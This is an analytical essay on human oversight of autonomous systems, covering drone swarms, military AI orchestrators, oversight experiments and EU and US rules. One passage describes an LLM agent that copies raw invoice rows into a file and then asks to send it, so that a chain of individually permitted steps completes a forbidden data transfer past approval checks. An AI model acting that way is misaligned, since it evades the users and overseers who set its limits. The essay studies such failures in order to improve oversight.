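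After an accident, people tend to blame the last person who could have acted, because it is easy to imagine that person acting differently. In the Uber case, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. People often call her a moral crumple zone. That description is only partly fair, because watching the road was her job and she could have put the phone away. But Uber's managers could have predicted that some operators would stop watching, and they had more time than she did to do something about it.

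In San Francisco, most of the criticism went to the company. The remote staff were numerous and anonymous, and no video showed any of them making a mistake. This fits Elish's view that blame falls on an operator who played a visible part. If a single shift manager had seen the requests climbing at 5 pm and pressed a button to keep the service running, more of the criticism might have gone to that person.

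## Military drone swarms in trials and in use

Armed forces, unlike robotaxi companies, want machines that divide a mission among themselves and take over from any the enemy shoots down. Most swarms they have tried or used so far don't appear to contain generative AI. The clearest attempt to add it is a contest in the United States.

### The orchestrator contest

On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in awards, for an orchestrator that could take a commander's orders by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), lists the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as partners. Companies work through a series of sprints, and those that fail one drop out.

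In November 2024 the Pentagon chose Anduril, Swarm Aero and L3Harris to build prototype software that would help thousands of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles work together, according to Defense News' *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024). The newer contest concerns how a person gives such a fleet its orders. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wanted commanders to speak plainly instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also wanted faster operations and a human who understands at all times what the system is doing and why. Speed and understanding conflict whenever a person needs more time to understand a plan than the faster pace allows.

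According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the contest was to last six months and have five phases, with target acquisition and then engagement in the later ones. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology, by contrast, would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). Several defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder.

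Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, although its proposal had been among the successful ones, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision came after an internal ethics review, which suggests but doesn't prove a moral objection.

The orchestrator contest would have ended in July if it ran for six months from January, but the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a winner. It does publish a leaderboard for Drone Dominance, a separate contest to find cheap drones. Without results from the orchestrator contest, outsiders cannot tell how often the software misunderstood an order, or whether any company reached the phase in which drones engage targets.

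It is also unclear how firm OpenAI's limit is. In a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that it could use commercial AI regardless of the maker's guidelines as long as it followed US law. A company that wants its model used only for translation would therefore be wise to put that in the contract and build the software so that the model cannot do anything else.

### What a translator has to decide

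Suppose an officer has six unarmed drones, two of which are watching a road that civilians use to leave a village. She says, "Keep an eye on the bridge and tell me if anything changes." The order involves no weapon or target, so it falls well within the limit that OpenAI reportedly set. The software still has to settle at least five questions before any drone can move.

| Her words | What the software must decide | What depends on it |
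|---|---|---|
| "the bridge" | The road bridge, or the railway bridge two kilometres north | Which crossing nobody watches |
| "Keep an eye on" | One drone all the time, or four drones every half hour | Whether the village road loses its drones |
| "anything" | Whether a cyclist counts, or only vehicles | Which events she never hears about |
| "changes" | A difference from this moment, or from a normal day | Whether she learns of a gun that was already there |
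| "tell me" | At once by radio, or in the next summary | Whether a transmission gives away a drone's position |

With only two options in each row, her sentence fits 32 different missions (2⁵). An engineer could reasonably make some of the choices in advance because they are technical. But deciding whether to move the drones away from the village road requires weighing information about the enemy against the safety of civilians.

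The software's reports can later affect decisions to use weapons. Suppose it reports "three vehicles crossing" because it has a single label for all vehicles, and two of the three are ambulances. An hour later, the officer has to decide whether to order artillery fire on the bridge. Although the model has not selected a target, its report affects what she knows about the one she is considering.

"Translation only" could also mislead readers about the system as a whole, even if it describes OpenAI's model accurately. The model might faithfully translate the officer's order as "observe" and "bridge" and leave everything else blank. Another company's planner would then choose the number of drones and take them from the village road. The officer would have left those judgements to software, though not to generative AI. OpenAI's limit applies only to its own part of the system, so the commander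 may still be delegating a great deal.

If the translator left every decision to the officer, it would have to ask her five questions about one short sentence, and she might as well go back to the menus. Somebody has to choose which gaps in an order the translator should ask about. Asking which bridge she meant takes a few seconds and prevents the mission from going to the wrong place. The limit is still useful because a person can catch a misheard word before it leads to an attack. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees and how much time she has to decide.

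### Small swarms in Ukraine

The drone swarms used in battle so far are much smaller than the word "swarm" suggests. Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a March 2026 article from The Economist reprinted in The Straits Times. Armies want one person to control several drones instead. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when one operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attacked it automatically.

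That is three drones per person in combat, compared with the 40 robots that one operator supervised in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Such a test shows at most that the drones can fly and communicate together, not that one operator can follow all 25 well enough to notice two heading for the wrong building.

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help develop the system and urge NATO to adopt this kind of technology, so they have an interest in reporting a high figure. The count also starts well over a year before the reported first success of the three-drone team. Many of the missions may therefore have involved a single drone, so the total is weak evidence about the use of swarms.

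Fink and Westlake describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack, while the software works out which drone is best placed to continue. This is compatible with bombers that attack "automatically" if the operator has already chosen the target and the software handles only the approach and the timing. But circumstances can change after the operator confirms the target, for example if a family walks up to the vehicle, so somebody must still be watching and able to call the bombers off.

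Other systems divide the work in a similar way. Pasika, from Sine Engineering, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there until they receive orders to strike targets that the operator has identified. With Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, the operator selects a target and the software does the rest, including replacing a lost drone with another. A Ukrainian National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults. His account is more credible than a press release because he uses the system rather than sells it, but he was not counting its mistakes.

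Drones that use simple coordination can fail as a group. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which determine their order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn, and those behind it may follow.

Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because larger groups need radio networks that are hard to scale. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, and The Economist thought swarms might have been involved. The number of drones alone doesn't show whether they were, because drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm. None of these accounts mentions a language model, so they are evidence about robot teams under human supervision, not generative AI.

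### A drone that chose its own target

In a Swedish test in January 2026, the software went further and picked the target. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other targets it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. Someone pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by in case of trouble.

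The AI was a small computer-vision model that runs on the drone and recognises objects in images. It produces no text or plans, and the test involved one drone, not a team. Besides pressing the button, people set the parameters for attacking that type of vehicle, and the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn, as Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). Much of the published detail comes from Scaleout's own video and posts. Tom's Hardware notes that the company cannot point to a NATO procurement order or any use in combat.

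With a working video link, the standby pilot would have had up to two minutes after the search to object to the target. But the drone completed its mission without needing communications, which Scaleout presents as protection against jamming. If the link were jammed in battle, a pilot who could veto the strike on the test range would be unable to see the target or stop the attack.

### Danger, jamming and speed

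An opinion article in The Cipher Brief explains why soldiers in Ukraine want machines with more autonomy. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week, and many front-line units are at only 50–60% of full strength. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes 24 to 72 hours. For a commander in this position, removing people from the front is a moral duty as well as a practical need.

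That is a strong argument for moving operators away from the front, but moving them doesn't require full autonomy, because an operator in a distant city can still choose every target. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, aims in the near term to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country. His ultimate objective is full autonomy.

If jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, a drone that depends on remote control is useless. One answer is to let the drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) quotes the maker of a drone that can fly itself to "an operator-selected target" without communications. Once the link is gone, the operator can't change the target or call off the attack.

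Speed is the best reason to let a machine choose targets, at least in defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could let more drones through, and more people could die. A mistaken interception also usually does less harm than a mistaken strike on the ground, because attack drones carry nobody. But the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that a mistaken interception can still kill people, and commanders would have to keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

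These arguments justify fairly narrow kinds of delegation. Letting a swarm search a town and attack anyone it classifies as a soldier needs a further argument, because the operators could be far away and the soldiers are rarely within seconds of killing anyone.

### When approval becomes nominal

The main argument against autonomy is that human approval can still be required after it has stopped catching mistakes. Ukraine's Avengers system analyses images from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People still check the targets and decide which to attack, but at that rate a new one arrives about every 50 seconds.

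More staff would solve part of this problem. If a proper review takes five minutes, 12,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, which 25 people could finish in a 40-hour week. An army also needs to review only the targets it intends to attack, and scarce ammunition limits that number. Whether it can handle the volume of reviews therefore depends on its priorities as much as on human limits, although a short-handed army may struggle to spare 25 trained people. Extra staff can't help when a single decision must be made in less than a second.

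The Cipher Brief article shows that the conditions for careless approval exist, but it does not fully support its conclusion that Ukraine provides empirical evidence that human oversight is being eroded. It does not report how many wrong targets reviewers approved, and it gives no details for its claim that people have already rubber-stamped AI recommendations in Gaza. Skitka's experiments on automation bias make the danger plausible, but an analyst who knows that people may die could be more careful than the students in those experiments, or less careful because of exhaustion.

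### Cummings's case for a ban

In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues that governments should keep generative AI out of weapons until researchers can predict its hallucinations, outputs that are partly or wholly made up. She opposes giving generative AI any influence on the control, direction or supervision of a weapon. That would rule out using it to translate orders for armed drones or to choose their targets.

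Cummings's argument begins with how uncertain a task is. Keeping a drone level takes skill and following a route takes rules, and conventional software does both reliably. An operator needs knowledge to form a new plan when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when even the relevant facts are unclear. Cummings's example is a plant in Iraq with a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory. The United States bombed it in 1991 and said the sign was a ruse to hide a biological weapons plant. To decide whether to bomb it, somebody had to judge what the plant had made before, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

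Companies hope that generative AI can supply this kind of judgement. Cummings argues that it has neither the knowledge nor the expertise, and that its hallucinations add uncertainty to a situation that already has too much. She doesn't think a human supervisor solves the problem, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and may then follow the system's recommendation without question. In war, they would often have too little time to question it.

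She compares this with self-driving cars, which sometimes brake for objects that aren't there. Such false detections have caused about twice as many crashes as missed objects. Military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment, while generative AI went to market without any military testing. She concludes that nobody yet understands how generative AI fails.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites research in which GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol completed roughly 74% of the simulated missions in MAGMA-Bench. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but models have surely improved. This doesn't defeat her argument, because failing one mission in four is still far too often for a weapon. She is also wrong that a neural network gives a different output every time it runs. A fixed network can give the same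 output each time, but a repeated mistake is no safer. Her argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can predict which orders will go wrong, which is still true.

Cummings herself addresses the objection that AI of this kind cannot mature without exposure to the real world. Nobody knew how common phantom braking was until companies collected data from actual roads. She accepts that simulation would probably never be enough, and proposes both a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges where weapons can be tested in realistic conditions without endangering the public. This is a good answer, though a test range can include only the deceptions its designers think of.

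A better reply is that people can limit the harm from a model's errors without being able to predict when it will hallucinate. If the control software accepts only a fixed list of reconnaissance commands, the worst the model can do directly is send unarmed drones to the wrong place. This seems a sufficient reason to exempt some unarmed uses from the ban, provided people treat the resulting reports as possibly wrong.

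A list of permitted commands is not an adequate safeguard when a valid command can kill. It would not stop "Attack the northern bridge", which is a valid command whether or not the commander said "northern". Cummings is therefore right to object to letting a model's interpretation of a spoken order determine what a weapon attacks. An army could avoid this error by requiring the commander to mark the target on a map herself and leaving the rest of the order to the model. Cummings would presumably still object, because the model would influence how the weapon reaches its target.

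She goes too far when she extends the ban to every safety-critical system, meaning any whose use could directly or indirectly injure someone. That would include the flood search, where doing without the orchestrator can also lead to deaths if planning by hand is slower, so the risks of using it and of not using it have to be compared. Holding fire can lead to deaths too, but a commander who is unsure what is inside a factory can often wait.

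### What states agreed in Geneva

In September 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons. The United States had sought flexibility in the wording on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text was not yet public the next day (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week.

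An automatic transcript of his speech appears under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the text requires control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. He said it also calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. The call for understanding resembles the tracing condition of meaningful human control, though a legal text about states need not identify which person understands the weapon.

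The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. In a session on 4 September, transcribed by the United Nations, in den Bosch explained how the definition treats a group of targets. A weapon can fall outside it if the people planning the attack have picked out the particular formation to be attacked. The weapon falls inside if they name only a category of target and it determines which objects in that category to attack.

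By this test, the Swedish drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon, because it searched for a type of vehicle and chose one. Swarmer's three-drone team probably wouldn't count if the operator actually picks each target and the bombers can't pick one without him. Translation software has no weapon of its own, but it could be part of one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which could include an orchestrator and the armed drones it directs.

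The states agreed that human judgement is necessary, but not on how much is needed. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. If the requirement is interpreted loosely enough, an officer who approves each target after three seconds would meet it.

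The review conference in November did not resolve this. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three could have blocked it.

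### The American rule

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, sets the general standard that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cipher Brief, it also allows weapons to select and attack targets under human supervision when a defence has very little time, for instance against a mass attack on a base or a ship. The supervisor is then on the loop and may have only a few seconds to veto an attack. This is more permissive than Cummings's description of the policy, which is that the department insists on a human in the loop when a weapon contains AI.

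The word "appropriate" sensibly allows for differences between settings, since intercepting a drone and bombing a factory require different amounts of thought. But the standard applies to the use of force, and a spoken reconnaissance order involves none. The officer who asked for news of the bridge could comply fully with the standard and still not know that her drones had left the village road.

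## Designing people into the loop: what has been tested and what the law asks

Suppose an orchestrator sends its supervisor 1,000 plans and changes of plan in one shift, and 1% of them are faulty. Checking each for 30 seconds would take her 8 hours and 20 minutes, longer than an eight-hour shift. If she spent only three seconds on each, she would finish in 50 minutes, but she could read little more than the place names and might approve all ten faulty plans.

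In the same 50 minutes, she could spend 30 seconds on each of 100 plans. If software could pick out 100 plans that included eight of the ten faulty ones, she would have a reasonable chance of catching those eight, but the other two would go ahead unchecked. If the designer puts a "confirm" button on all 1,000 plans, the supervisor has to choose what to look at herself, with only a few seconds for each plan.

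Rousi and colleagues called for people to keep helping to run a robot team, but a designer can't tell from that advice where those people should direct their attention. The table lists seven measures that might help. None of the tests of these measures combined several robots, generative AI and human supervisors.

| Measure | Where it was tried | Several robots | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
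| Handing a task back to the person for a while | Simulated cockpit | No | No |
| Letting trainees meet failures | Simulated spacecraft life support | No | No |
| Showing reasons and uncertainty | Simulated missions with unmanned vehicles | Yes | No |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Choices about meals | No | No |
| Sending help to the robot most at risk | 100 simulated robots and four real arms | Yes | No |
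| Approving a consequence instead of a single action | Office tasks | No | Yes |
| Stopping safely when nobody answers | Engineering rules, mostly for single machines | Rarely | No |

### Giving work back, and taking it away

If people stop watching a task because software does it, one remedy is to have them do it themselves again for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulator for three half-hour sessions while software monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the failures that the software missed. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they caught significantly more.

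The researchers gave these ten minutes to everyone in one group and, in another, only to people whose detection had fallen below a set standard. Both methods worked. The selective method takes less time but is harder to use outside a laboratory. Researchers can score detection because they know which failures they planted, and to score its supervisor, a control room would have to plant faults as well.

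In the flood search, the supervisor could plan one part of the district by hand every hour. This would take time, and her plan might be worse than the orchestrator's. Planning by hand might also help preserve her skill, but a 90-minute experiment can't show that.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested software that takes work away from a person who is struggling. Sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched for icons that moved on a map. Halfway through some five-minute missions, an aid began identifying the drone's targets for them. The fixed version always came on, while the adaptive version came on only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes.

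In the second half of the mission, people noticed 22.6% of the changes without the aid, 42.9% with the fixed version and 57.8% with the adaptive one. The aid clearly helped, but it is much less clear that adapting it to the person did. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed version. Because people received almost identical help in both versions, something else, perhaps chance, may explain the 15-point difference.

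A system could use both methods, returning work to the supervisor in quiet periods and removing it in busy ones. But she would then practise only on easy problems, and would have little experience of planning under pressure if the orchestrator failed at the height of a flood.

### Practising on failures

Warning people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

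In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the warned students had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

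The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment by members of the same team, where students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

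Practice on failures, like Skitka's training, helped against one kind of error but not the other. People seem to learn which function to distrust and keep trusting the rest. Practice with one kind of failure may not help with others, so a drill for the flood search should include a summary that leaves out a building, a plan with bad priorities and a drone that reports a false reason.

Such drills are cheap compared with redesigning an orchestrator. However, each group had only about a dozen students. The test also came straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a crew would need to repeat the drills. Checking the readings didn't prevent every error, since a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

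### Showing reasons, and deciding first

A supervisor can judge a plan more easily if she can see why the software chose it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a best plan and an alternative for every mission. The screen showed the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with the agent's reasoning and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

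People made better use of the agent when they saw more of its reasoning, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the flood search, because the agent made mistakes for the same kind of reason that an orchestrator might neglect the nursing home. But the agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, so people had plenty of reason to read its explanations. A supervisor who had seen hundreds of good plans might skip them.

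Explanations can't be judged by whether they raise trust, because a good explanation of a bad plan should lower it. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators' trust did not rise further when the interface also showed uncertainty, which may be good for safety.

This measure is harder to apply to an LLM. The agents in these experiments were not language models, and their designers controlled what the screen displayed. An LLM can write a fluent reason that had no influence on its plan, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that current models cannot reliably express their uncertainty. Showing facts that conventional software can verify, such as how long each care home will wait, would be safer than asking the model how confident it is.

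Another way to keep the advice from steering the supervisor is to make her decide before she sees it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions about meals with advice from a simulated AI. Designs that forced people to think, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation. The designs that reduced it most were also the least liked, and they helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

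The flood supervisor can't plan routes for twelve robots before every plan arrives, but she could name the three places that worry her most, which might take 20 seconds. Ordinary software could then point out any that the plan leaves until late. If she names the nursing home, she no longer has to notice that it is missing from a long list. Doing this for 1,000 plans would take more than five and a half hours, so it suits the first plan of a search and major revisions better than small changes.

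### Sending attention to the riskiest robot

Software can also rank the robots by how much they seem to need help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that gives priority to robots that have broken a constraint, such as tipping over, and to those whose control software is uncertain or likely to fail. A person then takes over the robot, and the whole fleet learns from what she does. The paper evaluates the method by how much the robots achieved for each unit of human effort.

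In simulations with 100 robots, the best version of the method achieved up to 8.8 times as much for the same human effort as the methods it was compared with. Software stood in for the human helpers, so they never got tired or distracted. A smaller trial used four real robot arms and two remote people. The experiments are good evidence that it matters which robot gets help, but they don't measure whether a person would catch a bad plan.

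The ranking depends on the software's ability to recognise trouble. A drone that searches the wrong street with high confidence gets a low priority. The neglected nursing home might not appear in the ranking at all, because every robot is working properly and the fault lies in the plan for the whole team. A designer could reduce this risk by adding some randomly chosen plans to the supervisor's list. If 20 of her 100 checks are random, they will rarely find a fault on any one shift, but over many shifts they would show how many faults the ranking misses.

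### Approving a consequence instead of an action

A harmful result can come from a series of steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an LLM agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Both the recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

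The flood search had the same problem when a series of sensible reassignments left the nursing home without a visit. The supervisor needed a line on the screen such as "After this change, no robot is due at the nursing home." Asking her to approve each reassignment would not have helped much.

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens in a study with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to judge 12 requests from office agents, and half of the requests broke the user's rule.

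| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but that extra gain is uncertain because the estimate, after statistical adjustment, ranged from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, which are the cases most like the nursing home, the log and the consequence screen did equally badly, with 7 bad approvals out of 30 each.

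If the supervisor had the best of these screens and performed as the volunteers did, reviewing her 1,000 plans would take more than nine hours. She would catch seven or eight of the ten faulty plans and reject about 140 good ones. In practice she would probably reject fewer good plans and miss more faulty ones, because half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than she would have.

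The software behind the screen was more effective than the screen itself. It records what the agent does, traces where each file came from and compares the result with the user's rule. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions by itself, two small LLM agents did something forbidden in 13 of 240 attacked runs, down from 110. The agents also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 206 of 240 instead of 214.

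This suggests it would work better for software to check every plan and for the supervisor to see only those it flags or cannot assess. In a separate test, the software flagged or could not assess 113 of 120 bad cases and 7 of 120 good ones. At those rates, it would send the supervisor about 67 of the 1,000 plans, including nine of the ten faulty ones. She could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in about 34 minutes.

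A robot team would be unlikely to match these rates. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the software's records, the software detected fewer violations, and blocking every case it couldn't judge cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Missing records would be common among drones with patchy radio links. The software also needs a rule to compare the plan with, such as the twenty-minute limit for care homes.

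### Stopping when nobody answers

All of these measures assume that the supervisor is available. If she is busy or the link fails, each robot needs a default action that does little harm. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires the car to begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk if the driver ignores a request to take over, though no earlier than ten seconds after the request. Many drones return to their launch point when they lose their radio link.

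Stopping a robot can sometimes be unsafe. Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while they waited for staff to answer. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and a ground vehicle that waits in rising water may be lost. Nguyen and colleagues note that a humanoid robot has to keep balancing even when its network connection fails, so cutting its power could make it fall on someone nearby.

Designers should therefore choose a default for each question a robot might ask, in case nobody answers. A drone that wants to leave the school for a heat signal could stay at the school if it gets no reply within a minute. A vehicle that asks whether to enter deep water could back away to higher ground. But the robots will miss some good opportunities while they wait, and if all twelve fall back at once, the search stops. A crew could test the defaults by telling the supervisor to ignore her screen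 for five minutes during a drill and seeing where the robots end up.

### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect and, worse, that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate. An agency can justify using a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

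If tests showed that the flood orchestrator overlooks care homes, a city might still buy it on the grounds that a supervisor confirms every plan. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to show that it is appropriate to use the algorithm at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the case and reject it.

Green is right that nobody should count on a safeguard without evidence that it works. Volunteers in the battery-disassembly pilot approved every plan, but the researchers hadn't planted any bad ones, so the pilot couldn't show whether people would catch them. His argument does not show that removing the supervisor would be safer. Without her, the city would still have an orchestrator that overlooks care homes, and any faults she does catch would go through. The study by Hossain and colleagues also suggests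 that people's ability to oversee a system depends on its design, since the share of bad requests they approved ranged from 55% to 24%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

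This is what we would expect if people can't reliably tell good advice from bad. The volunteers turned down one good request in seven, which shows how easily a reviewer can overrule a system when it is right.

This does not establish that people should stay out of the loop. The comparison is demanding because it assumes that somebody already knows whether the person or the AI is better at the task. A city that cannot yet tell whether its orchestrator outperforms its incident commanders has to decide without that knowledge. The combinations also did considerably better on average than people working alone.

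Most of the experiments scored how often people were right, but a supervisor's main job may be to prevent a few disasters. A supervisor who made 20 routes slightly slower but caught the one plan that abandons the nursing home could still do more good than harm. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to score the plans by their consequences.

The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most work with LLM orchestrators. In the chemical-plant simulation by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, plans were worse when either the system or the human check was missing. The two comparisons come from different parts of the study, so they don't prove that the combination beat both the people and the model. They suggest that people can improve plans considerably when the model's own plans are mediocre, but this benefit should shrink as models improve.

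### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

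The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act covers robots unevenly. It exempts AI that serves only military purposes, so it does not cover the swarms in Ukraine. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and civil drones, but the EU is supposed to take its requirements into account when it writes rules under vehicle and aviation law. As passed in 2024, the Act treated AI in industrial machinery as high-risk if the AI was a safety component and the machine needed an outside assessment.

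The flood orchestrator could fall under the Act for a different reason. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise their calls. Software that decides whether rescuers go to the school or the nursing home seems to fit, whatever kind of robot goes with them. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, so the software's maker might argue that the model only translates the supervisor's words. That defence would be weak if the model also chooses the order of the buildings.

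The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more specifically with supervising robots. It covers autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, and would probably cover the four ground vehicles in the flood search but not the drones. If a machine needs a supervisory function, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is going, and alert her to present or impending dangers that require her to step in. She must be able to remotely stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

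### The duties compared with the experiments

The requirement for a safe halt is the best supported because it depends more on engineering than on people staying alert. Testers can check whether a vehicle stops on command and where it ends up. The duty to let people understand and override the output also fits the evidence that people decide better when they can see the relevant facts, though Article 14 does not specify which facts.

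The clause on automation bias looks much weaker. A maker might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, four in five students who had received a similar warning missed the first silent failure. Drills with realistic failures would be a better way to comply, but the article doesn't require them.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately. In Skitka's study, pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than people working alone, but they worked side by side. Two people who check independently might do better.

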